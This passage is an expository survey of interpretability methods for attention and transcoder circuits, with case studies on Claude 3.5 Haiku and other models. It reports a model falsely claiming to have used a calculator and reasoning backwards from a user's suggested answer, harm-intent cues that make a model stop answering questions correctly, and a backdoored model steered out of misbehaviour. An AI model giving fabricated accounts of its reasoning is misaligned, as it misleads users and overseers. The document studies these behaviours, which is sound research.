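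| "Correct answer" active on A as well | 4, 4, 0 | 0.50 |

Kamath and colleagues found this pattern in the real model. A fairly small set of heads tended to attend to correct answers in general, because of the query-side bias, and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this account by suppressing "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C, and the results supported it. How the model computes those features is less clear. It seems to combine features for 1945 as the end of the war with features for the question's wording, but error nodes hid most of the inputs from other tokens.

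In November 2025, Anthropic described using the method to explain a failure on similar questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers added a statement that the user intended harm. QK attribution showed "harm detection" features on the key side interacting with "refusal" features on the query side to lower the score of the correct answer. Suppressing one refusal feature in the queries restored accuracy to 93%, which is strong evidence that the interaction matters.

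### Which heads carried an edge

Explaining a head's attention is useful only if the researcher knows that the head contributed to the edge being studied, which is hard to work out with transcoders. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, so information can cross each attention layer in 13 ways, through one of the heads or along the residual stream. Two features with four attention layers between them are so connected by $13^4=28{,}561$ possible paths.

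Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing SAE features after every layer, so that each edge spans one layer and passes through at most one head. They can then calculate each head's share of the edge. However, the graph has to cross the original nonlinear MLP layers, so it loses the main advantage of transcoders. They also tried keeping transcoders and adding a sparse dictionary for the attention layers, but reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph.

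Sometimes the explanation for a model's answer lies in which attention heads are involved. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The graphs for the two questions didn't explain the opposite answers, because in both, generic noun features and "banana" features fed the features that led to the answer. But "banana" and "yellow" together raised the attention scores of one group of heads and lowered those of another, while "banana" and "red" did the reverse. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished 18+5=23 from 18+6=23. The researchers found no clear evidence in either task that the model first computed the right answer and then compared it with the one given.

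When several heads share a behaviour, QK attribution lists each one separately, and the researcher has to combine them. Kamath and colleagues had to alter the keys of roughly 3–10% of heads to stop Haiku from completing a second "Aunt" with "Sally". When they froze the attention of all the other heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough, so they suspect that when one head stops attending, a later one takes over.

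### Scores, patterns and general rules

QK attribution explains a raw score, but attention depends on how that score compares with the scores at other positions. In the last row of the table above, B's raw score is still 4, but its share of the attention has halved because of a feature on A. Researchers can inspect the scores at other positions by hand, but Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to find the ones that mattered.

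Each attribution also describes a single prompt, which can mislead researchers about what a head does in general. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for examining heads across large amounts of text, gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and one early head attends from the second part to the first. Attributions on individual examples suggested that it does so for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

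*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) tries to state general rules instead. It treats each pair of features as a template in which "a" followed later by "b" makes an output feature more or less likely. *Feature-Resolved Attention*, by Manning-Coe, Aljaafari and colleagues, also decomposes attention feature by feature. Its main evidence comes from steering a small model trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. Changing the feature-level contributions to attention suppressed the misbehaviour completely.

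All of these methods describe heads, but a head may be the wrong unit of analysis. The head that links the two parts of a year also links pieces of long words and attends from one line break to the previous one. These three behaviours form separate clusters in its queries, keys and outputs. One behaviour may also be spread over several heads, which researchers call attention superposition. A polysemantic head doesn't by itself imply superposition, because a head can write each behaviour along a different direction. A neuron writes along only one direction, so later layers need other neurons to distinguish its meanings.

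### Replacing the heads with sparse ones

The counterpart of a transcoder for attention would replace a few complicated heads with many simple ones. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, built such a network, called low-rank sparse attention or Lorsa. It receives the same input as the original attention layer and learns to predict the layer's output. Each Lorsa head $h$ reads along one direction $w_v^h$ and writes along one direction $w_o^h$:

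$$z_t^h=\sum_{s\le t}A^h_{t,s}\,(w_v^h\cdot x_s),\qquad \text{output}_t=\sum_{h\,\in\,\text{TopK}}z_t^h\,w_o^h$$

Only the heads with the largest $z_t^h$ contribute at each position. For Pythia-160M, He and colleagues replaced the 12 heads in each layer with about 6,000, of which 64 are active per token. For Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced the 32 heads in each layer with about 32,000, of which 128 are active per token.

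When Llama was given "36+62=", three Lorsa heads carried information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to last digits from 4 to 6, and one to last digits from 6 to 8, and only 36 satisfies all three conditions. On Pythia, Lorsa's automated interpretability scores were about equal to those of SAEs trained on the attention output. Lorsa scored higher in six of 24 comparisons and lower in three, with no significant difference in the rest.

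Lorsa learns from the layer's total output, so one unit can capture a behaviour that several original heads share. He et al. report that about a quarter of the units do this. One that predicts a repeated "you" corresponds almost equally to two heads in the same layer, but each of those heads already copies repeated text recognisably. Luger et al. look for a stricter kind of example, a behaviour that makes sense only when several heads are viewed together, and they know of no confirmed case in a real language model. Decomposing the weights provides separate evidence, since it also yields parts that span several heads.

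Lorsa simplifies what a head copies much more than how it selects the positions it attends to. Its queries and keys have as many dimensions as those of the original heads, because performance dropped when He and colleagues made them smaller. To save parameters, Lorsa shares queries and keys across groups of 64 heads in Pythia and 128 in Llama, so it's unclear whether each head can be understood separately. Most of the heads were inactive, and the method can't merge a behaviour spread over several layers.

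Luger and colleagues also object that if a head's real function is to copy whatever word followed the current one last time, units with one output direction must split that function up by word. Lorsa's separate units for repeating "you", "ve" and last names look like this kind of splitting. The head that selects multiple-choice answers may pose the same problem. On ordinary text, it also picks out relevant content in sentiment labels and dialogues, using different features each time. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is one behaviour that needs many dimensions.

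Lorsa nevertheless lets researchers put attention in the same graph as MLP transcoders. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. They use a set of Lorsa heads and transcoders that the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University released in April 2026, according to Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page. Each active Lorsa head is a node, and selecting it shows the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to its attention.

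### Transcoders for queries and keys

A forum report from 17 November 2026 by nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, divides the problem differently. It uses one kind of transcoder for the MLP layers of GPT-2, another for the values that heads copy, and a third for queries and keys. The third kind consists of two networks per layer. Both read the normalised residual stream, and their features write directly to the queries or keys of every head in that layer:

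$$\hat q_{t,h}=b^Q_h+\sum_i a_i\,u^Q_{i,h},\qquad \hat k_{s,h}=b^K_h+\sum_j b_j\,u^K_{j,h},\qquad \hat S_{h,t,s}=\frac{\hat q_{t,h}\cdot\hat k_{s,h}}{8}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are again the activations at the two positions, and 8 is the square root of 64, the dimension of a GPT-2 head. Expanding the product gives a sum over pairs of features, as in QK attribution. These features need to represent only what affects attention, whereas an SAE has to represent everything in the residual stream. About 10 to 20 are active per token, with later layers needing more, so a raw score has roughly 100 to 400 feature pairs to inspect, plus the bias terms.

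Heads in one layer that share a behaviour can use the same query and key features, because each feature has a separate output vector for every head. This shows what the heads have in common without merging them. Heads in different layers still have separate dictionaries. Having few active features does not guarantee accuracy, which depends on how closely the reconstructed attention pattern matches the original. A small error in a raw score can matter a great deal if two positions are nearly tied.

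### Training the model to attend to less

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, change the model itself. They add a gate to every pair of positions in every head. The gate is more likely to open when the dot product of the query and the key is higher, and a closed gate lets no information pass. Further training minimises the expected number of open gates, subject to a chosen limit on the prediction loss. If the loss exceeds the limit, training automatically puts less weight on closing gates.

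GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections, and the open model OLMo-7B kept 0.44%. For GPT-2, which was run on 64-token texts, that is fewer than ten connections per head. The loss was allowed to rise slightly, from 3.48 to 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to 2.29 for OLMo. OLMo also largely kept its benchmark scores.

The sparse models were much easier to analyse. Accounting for 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right answer when copying a string of letters took 61 heads in the original and nine in the sparse version. The researchers also trained CLTs on both versions and compared ten attribution graphs. Explaining 90% of an edge took 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model, and calculating one graph took minutes instead of hours. For "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the influence from the "large" features to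 the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original.

This training concentrates a behaviour in fewer heads, though the five heads in the last example still work in parallel. It doesn't explain how the behaviour was distributed over heads in the original model. When Draye and colleagues ranked heads by importance on two tasks, the top heads of the original and sparse models overlapped by only 40–50%. Within matching heads, 5–10% of the connections agreed, compared with 2–5% for heads paired at random. They accept this as a consequence of the method, which is meant to produce a model with simpler circuits. A developer could use the sparse model in place of the original and study it directly, but a circuit found in it is only a hypothesis about the original.

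## What transcoder circuits have revealed inside models

Graphs that freeze attention leave out part of the computation, but researchers have still used them to produce testable explanations. The best-known are in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a set of case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025). In each study, they drew a graph for one prompt, fixed the labels and groups of features, and then tested the graph on the original model.

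The case studies were selected because they succeeded. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs covered only a small part of what the model did. Each case therefore shows that a mechanism exists in at least one context, but not how common it is. Lindsey and colleagues regard a change in the model's answer as the most important evidence for a graph.

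### Questions that take two steps

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed two routes to this answer, one that first works out that Dallas is in Texas and one that uses a memorised link between the two cities. In the first, features for Dallas promoted features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". In the second, the Dallas features had direct edges to "Austin" features.

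The experiments supported the two-step route. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it give answers that were not capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento", as in the experiment on Gemma 2 2B. Some replacements needed stronger activations, mainly when the new place was not a US state. None of these experiments isolates the direct route, so the only evidence for it is the graph, and a CLT can also produce a direct edge by skipping a step that the model takes.

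A medical prompt gave a similar result. It described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and asked which one other symptom to check for. Haiku's answer was "visual disturbances". In the graph, her pregnancy and blood pressure activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt does not mention, and the preeclampsia features promoted features for its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the answer changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder disorders that had also appeared in the graph. This prompt described a textbook case. The graph for a man with possible heart disease was harder to read, and the researchers could not tell whether the model had compared the two likely diagnoses.

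### Planning a rhyme

Given a first line ending in "grab it", Haiku completed a couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, promoted by features for the sound of "it". Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

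To test whether these features mattered, the researchers suppressed them and added a feature for "green". This changed the last word of the line when done at the line break, but had no effect at other tokens. Suppressing the "rabbit" features alone made the model write a different line that led naturally to "habit". The "rabbit" features also appeared in the graph for "like", three words before the end, and suppressing them changed the wording there too. The plan therefore influenced how the model built the line as well as how it ended.

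In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. Such features can therefore control how a line ends even in poems that weren't hand-picked, though the experiment doesn't measure how often the model plans without intervention. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems, either because the CLT missed some or because the model sometimes writes a line without planning its last word. A later section covers how planning changes with model size.

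### Adding by parallel paths

For "36+59=", the graph showed two main paths that together gave 95. One estimated the size of the answer, in which features for numbers near 36 and near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. The other computed the last digit exactly, through a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which promoted answers ending in 5.

Lindsey and colleagues compare the features in the second path to entries in a memorised addition table. There is a mathematical reason to expect such entries. Suppose a feature adds up separate contributions from the two numbers, so that its pre-activation is $h(a,b)=u(a)+v(b)+c$. Then

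$$h(1,4)+h(2,3)=h(1,3)+h(2,4)$$

If the feature is active on both 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, so no single feature of this kind can detect every pair that sums to 5 and nothing else. The network needs an intermediate step, and features for particular pairs of digits provide one.

Anthropic's researchers tested the two paths by suppressing the features for the 6 in 36. This weakened the last-digit path but left the estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98. That would make sense if the 9 had replaced the missing 6, since 9+9 ends in 8. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The experiment confirms that the paths are largely separate, but replacing one digit with the other doesn't explain every answer.

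The feature for 6+9 was also active in texts with no visible sum. One was a list of academic references in which the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6+9 feature with one for 9+9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model therefore reuses part of its addition table for a different task, although the researchers could not fully explain how it recognises that the task calls for addition.

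### Written reasoning that does not match the computation

When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Haiku described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the graph for its answer showed the parallel paths. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to describe addition separately during training, and that its descriptions imitate explanations written by people.

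This matters more when a model writes out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought reasoning). Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples. In the first, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it used the square root of 64, as it had written in its steps. The other two required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute directly. In one of them, it claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. This is weak evidence that it guessed, because the CLT could have missed a calculation.

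In the last example, the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the next step was to multiply it by 5. In the graph, features for the user's 4 and for division by 5 led to 0.8, so the model had worked backwards from the suggested answer. Suppressing either group of features moved the model away from 0.8.

The researchers also changed the user's suggested number. The written reasoning for the cosine problem always ended at the new suggestion, while the model kept answering the square-root problem correctly. This test confirms that the cosine answer depended on the hint, and it does not require a transcoder. The graph showed how the hint entered the calculation, but not why the model attended to it, because attention was frozen. The researchers already suspected what they would find, so the example provides little evidence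 about whether graphs would expose misleading reasoning that nobody expected.

### Declining to answer and acting a part

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku responds that it can't find a record of him. Without the chat format, it completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Its training as an assistant evidently taught it to avoid such guesses, and Lindsey and colleagues looked for the mechanism.

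The graph for the apology contained a group of "can't answer" features with direct input from features that are active in almost any conversation with a user, which suggests that the model declines to answer by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened the "can't answer" features. On a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed both the "can't answer" and the unfamiliar-name features. Earlier research with SAEs had found features for known and unknown entities, and the graphs added an account of how they interact.

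Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made the model name an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". These results fit the proposed circuit. However, activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and most experiments needed activations far above their normal level. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

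The circuit also suggests how some hallucinations arise. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because the model recognised his name. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. In this example, the circuit seems to have responded to a familiar name as if the model also knew the requested fact.

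A persona can activate a related path. In August 2025, Anthropic described a preliminary study of a single graph, from a prompt telling Haiku that it was a preschool student. When asked for the square root of 27, the model responded that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. It answered correctly when told it was a graduate student or given no such instructions. In the graph, features for preschool children led to features for speaking as a child, which promoted "I don't know", although the prompt mentioned neither childhood nor age.

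Anthropic tested parts of this account by strengthening individual features. When asked "How old are you?", the model originally said that it was an AI, but tripling the activation of one role-play feature changed the answer to "I'm 5 years old!". Another feature, for problems that can't easily be solved, was active when the model played a preschooler and was asked for the square root of 27. It was not active for the square root of 25, which the model answered. Strengthening the feature on the easier question made the model more likely to decline. The feature was also active when the model played a graduate student and answered correctly, so difficulty alone does not produce the refusal. These experiments support individual links, but one graph can't show whether other personas work the same way.

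### One set of features for several languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They identified 27 features as part of a shared, multilingual circuit. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, though only ten appeared in all three pruned graphs. Other features tracked the language and determined which word for "large" the model produced.

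They tested the division by changing one part at a time. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt, even though the new features came from an English prompt. Replacing "small" with "hot" produced the opposite of "hot" in each language. Changing the early features that detect the language changed the language of the answer. The synonym features had to reach about four times their normal activation before the answer changed, but this level was similar in all three languages.

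The graph left out an important connection, because the features for opposites seemed to influence the features for "large" mainly by changing attention patterns. The shared features for "large" also had stronger direct connections to English words than to French or Chinese ones, which suggests that English is a default. Outsiders can't test whether this default comes from the amount of English in Haiku's training data, because only Anthropic can retrain the model on different data.

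In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained their own models to study this. Four were 12-layer models with about 178 million parameters. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of their training data, with the rest divided equally among German, French, Arabic and Chinese. A fifth model was trained without English, and four smaller models had four layers. The researchers trained CLTs on equal amounts of each language so that the features would not favour the dominant language.

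To measure how multilingual a feature is, they counted the text sequences on which it was active in each language. If $p_l$ is the share in language $l$, the score is

$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln 5}\sum_{l} p_l\ln p_l$$

A feature active in only one language scores 0, and one equally active in all five scores 1. A feature equally active in only two scores $\ln 2/\ln 5\approx0.43$.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the end. This pattern held whatever share of the training data was English, and even in the model trained without English, where the score peaked around layers 5 and 6. Shared features therefore don't require a dominant language, or English in particular. The four-layer models did not show the pattern. Harrasse and colleagues attribute this to depth, but those models were also trained on different texts (translated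 children's stories).

A few features in the last layers were active on 50–100% of the tokens in a particular language. When the researchers set one language's features to zero and added another's, the right word in the new language rose in the model's ranking, but making it the top answer usually took further changes or a search for the right intervention strength. The experiment confirms that these features influence the output language, but not that they control it alone.

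Harrasse and colleagues also report that, for each language other than English, 77–84% of the features specific to that language are shared with English. This is hard to reconcile with their definition, under which at least half the sequences that activate a language-specific feature must be in that language. Two languages could share such a feature only if each accounted for exactly half of those sequences.

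The models perform better in English even though they share so much between languages. Harrasse and colleagues point first to tokenisation. Although they trained the tokeniser on equal amounts of each language, it split Arabic words into 1.97 tokens on average and English words into 1.53. The Arabic tokens also matched meaningful parts of words much less often than the English ones. The first few layers had to reassemble the words, and features for the task then received weaker input.

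One prompt called for the opposite of "men". In the model trained on 90% English, the Arabic graph lacked a group of features relating men and women found in most of the other languages' graphs, and a competing circuit that copied "men" from the prompt was active. When the researchers added the missing features and suppressed the copying ones, the model gave the correct Arabic word. This shows that the intervention was enough to correct the answer, but it is weaker evidence that low activation caused the mistake, because features related to women might promote the right word however the error arose. The researchers also built the groups by hand and tried strengths from 1 to 30 in each direction to find ones that worked.

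The researchers then trained the models further on Arabic, Chinese or German and updated the CLTs to match. The features changed most in the last layers, where the language-specific ones are, and the changed features became stronger. This fits the explanation that the shared circuits already existed but were too weakly connected to the output. The role of tokenisation is less certain because the researchers didn't compare tokenisers.

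### Answering questions about images

A vision-language model converts an image into tokens that a language model can process alongside text. In Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, an image encoder divides each picture into 4,096 patches and combines them into 256 image tokens. These enter a 34-layer transformer with the text. Transcoders can replace that transformer's MLP layers as usual, but their training data must include images, and researchers need a way to interpret features that are active on image tokens.

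*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* describes the first transcoder circuits in vision-language models. The researchers trained one transcoder per layer on plain text, captioned images and questions about images, with 48 features active per token. For each image token, they mapped the regions that the image encoder had attended to, which helped them label the features by hand. Features that combined an image with its meaning appeared only in the higher layers. The researchers also traced circuits for visual arithmetic and for an association between Mars and the space shuttle.

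They tested these circuits by changing individual features and by moving groups of features from one circuit to another. But they ran these experiments on the model with its MLP layers replaced by transcoders, and judged the effects by inspection. The results therefore confirm how the replacement model works, but the circuits remain hypotheses about the original Gemma model.

Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues studied which parts of an image lead the same model to write a particular word in a caption (*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, May 2026). They scored each image patch with transcoders and again with SAEs, removed the ten that each method scored highest, and measured how much the word's probability fell. In their examples, removing the patches chosen by transcoders lowered the probability more, and those patches matched the word better.

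This is good evidence that the chosen patches matter, since the test removes them from the input. It is less clear that the advantage comes from how transcoders divide up the computation. Each feature's score is its activation times $d_i\cdot g$, where $d_i$ is its decoder vector and $g$ measures how the MLP output affects the word. If a patch's score is simply the sum over its features, then in each layer

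$$\sum_i z_i\,(d_i\cdot g)=(\hat y-b_{\text{dec}})\cdot g$$

where $\hat y$ is the reconstructed MLP output. Both kinds of network reconstructed that output about equally well, leaving roughly 5% of the variance unexplained. The totals should then be nearly the same, apart from the bias terms and the errors.

As a control, Damianos and colleagues paired photographs with questions that need no image, such as "What is 20 + 30?". The graphs had very few connections between the image and the answer, so the method did not produce a visual explanation where none was needed. Removing the highest-scoring image patches also made almost no difference, but this result is less useful because removing any patches would have little effect when the answer doesn't depend on the picture.

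They also asked whether the shape of a graph could reveal a hallucination. They took 150 of the model's answers to questions from HaloQuest, a hallucination benchmark. GPT-5 had labelled 100 of these answers as hallucinated and 50 as correct. They described each answer's graph with five numbers.

| Property of the graph | Correct | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between connected tokens | 69.6 | 64.5 |
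| Entropy of feature contributions | 3.75 | 3.71 |
| Share of the strongest feature | 0.050 | 0.053 |
| Average path length | 3.14 | 3.13 |
| Layers spanned | 32.30 | 32.34 |

Only the differences in the first three rows were statistically significant. In hallucinated answers, information came from slightly nearer tokens and a few features dominated slightly more. A simple classifier using all five numbers reached an AUC of 0.68, meaning it would score a randomly chosen hallucination above a randomly chosen correct answer 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is too weak for a practical detector. The study included no interventions to test whether these differences cause hallucinations. Token distance also tends to grow with the length of the text, which could account for part of the result.

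### Generating images

Image generators need more changes to the method. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it over several steps, guided by a text prompt. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) adapts transcoders to one such model, FLUX.1[schnell], which the researchers ran with four steps. In the model's first 19 blocks, text and image tokens pass through separate MLP layers and exchange information only through attention, so they trained separate transcoders for text and image in each block.

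The same layer also receives very different inputs at different steps, as the noise gives way to a picture. Each transcoder adjusts for this by rescaling and shifting its input $x$ before the encoder reads it:

$$\tilde x=x\odot(1+s_t)+b_t$$

Here $s_t$ and $b_t$ are learned vectors for step $t$, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Without this adjustment, the text transcoders had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

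Each graph in this system explains one feature at one position and one step, not a whole image. For image features, the earlier features in a pruned graph account for only 46% of the target's value, while errors account for 30%. The graphs also leave out the model's last 38 blocks, which process text and image together. The experiments, however, run through the whole model, and the researchers judge the finished image.

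They selected their cases differently from Lindsey and colleagues. They inspected about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs. They kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the later experiment succeeded. For ten of the experiments, annotators compared images without knowing which intervention had produced them. The cases are still not a random sample of the model's behaviour.

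The prompt matters much more at the start of image generation than at the end. Across 20 image features, text accounted for 89.9% of the influence in the graphs at the first step and 5.4% at the last. Earlier research had found the same shift by other means, and some of it is inevitable because the image starts as noise. Suppressing the text features for a cat during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them during the last two steps removed it from none.

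The researchers also used the graphs to find features they would have missed by looking only for the most active ones. For "a baseball bat on a table", some text features responded to the words "baseball bat", while others in the graph responded to related words such as "batter" and "glove". Suppressing the first group replaced or removed the object in 45.8% of images. In 87.5% of images, suppressing the second group left an object of the same shape that no longer looked like a baseball bat.

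In another graph, a text feature active on the word "dog" had negative edges to cat features. The researchers suspected that it kept cats out of pictures of dogs. Reversing this feature alone never produced a cat, and suppressing the dog features alone produced one in 2.8% of images. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 36.1% of images. The combined test used weaker changes than the separate tests, so it doesn't isolate the suspected feature's contribution, but it suggests that removing the dog is usually not enough to make a cat appear.

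When asked for a white stop sign, the model often draws a red one. In the graph for a "red" image feature, text features for the object promoted red, while features for the requested colour opposed it. In the most careful comparison, Mazur and colleagues suppressed the red feature together with three others and compared several ways of choosing those three. They generated 240 images for each method from eight prompts, and one annotator labelled the images blind.

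| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red + the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Red + the three that stood out most against a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Red + the three most often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red + three chosen from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

Features chosen with the graph did not produce the requested colour significantly more often than those chosen by the best simple rule, which picked features that are often active together with the red one. The graph's features destroyed fewer objects, although the gap was smaller when a vision-language model relabelled the images. The researchers had already tested the graph's features on three of the eight prompts, which may have given those features an advantage. On one new prompt, for a blue strawberry,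 the graph's features destroyed the object in all 30 images, perhaps because a strawberry is hard to recognise without its red.

Mazur and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other image generators, using a vision-language model as the judge. They counted only prompts on which the unmodified model tended to get the colour wrong. On FLUX.1[dev], the graph's features corrected the colour in 81.9% of images, compared with 62.7% for features often active together with the red one. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the figures were 65.7% and 41.4%, but even the graph's features destroyed the object in a third of the images.

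## When a substitute network explains the original

Most of the circuits in the previous section came from a substitute for the original model. A substitute can give the same outputs as the original without using the same mechanism. Even a description that correctly identifies the mechanism on one input can be wrong for other inputs.

A function of a single number shows both gaps. Suppose a layer computes the absolute value of its input with two neurons, and a substitute computes it with one neuron and a linear path:

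$$\text{original: } \text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x),\qquad \text{substitute: } 2\,\text{ReLU}(x)-x$$

The two agree on every input, so comparing outputs cannot tell them apart. But at $x=3$, switching off the unit $\text{ReLU}(x)$ changes the original's output from 3 to 0 and the substitute's from 3 to −3. A skip transcoder could learn the substitute's formula. Its one feature would be active only on positive inputs, whereas on every nonzero input one of the original's neurons is active, so a penalty on the number of active features would favour the wrong mechanism.

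Suppose a researcher studies the original layer itself at $x=3$. The first neuron produces the whole output and the second produces nothing, so the layer seems to copy its input. That description is correct at $x=3$ but wrong for every negative input.

### A transcoder that memorises

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, explains why this problem became more serious when researchers moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes activations, so a poor choice of features mainly makes them harder to understand. Because a transcoder describes a computation, it can have readable features and a low error on its training data, yet compute the output differently from the original network and give wrong outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

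His example also uses the absolute value, this time of each entry in a vector. The original layer has two neurons per entry, $\text{ReLU}(x_i)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x_i)$. Most entries of a training input are zero, and the rest are random numbers between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs learns neurons almost identical to the original ones.

Olah then made one input appear repeatedly in the training data: $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$. When it made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a new kind of feature, which adds

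$$p\cdot\text{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x-b)$$

to the output. With $\lambda=1$ and $b=2$, for instance, the ReLU gives 1 at $p$, because $p\cdot p=3$. It gives 0 whenever only one or two of the first three entries are nonzero. The feature recognises one training example and writes out the answer. The original layer treats $p$ like any other input, so the transcoder has memorised something that the layer did not.

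The sparsity penalty encourages this memorisation. With the tanh penalty from the CLT objective and $c=1$, three separate features with activation 1 incur a total penalty of $3\tanh(1)\approx2.28$. The single memorising feature has a decoder vector of length $\sqrt3$, so its penalty is $\tanh(\sqrt3)\approx0.94$. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that memorisation depended on their product.

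Memorising one input also distorted the features for other inputs. The encoder vectors of the three ordinary features rotated so that these features stayed off at $p$, where the output would otherwise have been too large. For example, the feature $\text{ReLU}(x_1-\tfrac12x_2-\tfrac12x_3)$ is zero at $p$ and still equals $x_1$ when $x_1$ is positive and the other two entries are zero. But if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 0.8 and $x_3$ is zero, it gives 0.4 instead of 0.8.

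Text for training language models contains many repeated passages, such as software licences, so the conditions for a substitute network to memorise are common. But language models also memorise passages, and when the original model has done so, a memorising feature describes it correctly. The feature alone is not enough to tell which of the two networks memorised the passage.

A per-layer transcoder has to reproduce the layer's real output after a single nonlinear step, which limits how much its computation can differ from the layer's. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every operation, which would probably force them to be the same algorithm. The limit is weaker for CLTs, which can replace a deep circuit with several shallow ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a Boolean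 toy model.

### Matching derivatives

At $p$, the memorising transcoder and the original give the same output but respond differently to small changes. Raise the first entry from 1 to 1.1. The original's first three outputs become $(1.1,1,1)$. The memorising feature, with the constants above, gives $(1.1,1.1,1.1)$. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, records this difference. For the first three entries at $p$,

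$$J_{\text{original}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{memorised}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Olah therefore proposes adding the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss. Computing whole Jacobians for a large model would be very expensive. If $v$ is a random vector with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1, though,

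$$\mathbb E_v\,\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\,v-J_{\text{TC}}\,v\rVert_2^2=\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{TC}}\rVert_F^2$$

where the right-hand side is the sum of the squared differences between entries. Training can estimate it cheaply from a few random directions. In the toy model, the extra term removed the memorising feature, although the ordinary features for the first three entries remained slightly rotated.

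The transcoder can score well on this objective in an unintended way. A feature with large weights and a very negative bias is barely active, so it adds little to a penalty on activations, but it has a large derivative wherever it is on. The tanh penalty reduces the problem because it is closer to a count of active features.

Superposition is a harder obstacle. If the original layer spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, activating that feature produces one large term in the Jacobian and about nine small, unrelated ones. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would have to reproduce those side effects, which researchers want to leave out. Olah concludes that transcoders should match the Jacobian more closely, but not perfectly, and presents all of these results as preliminary. Matching derivatives also cannot distinguish the two absolute-value formulas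 at the start of this section, because they agree everywhere and so have the same derivatives.

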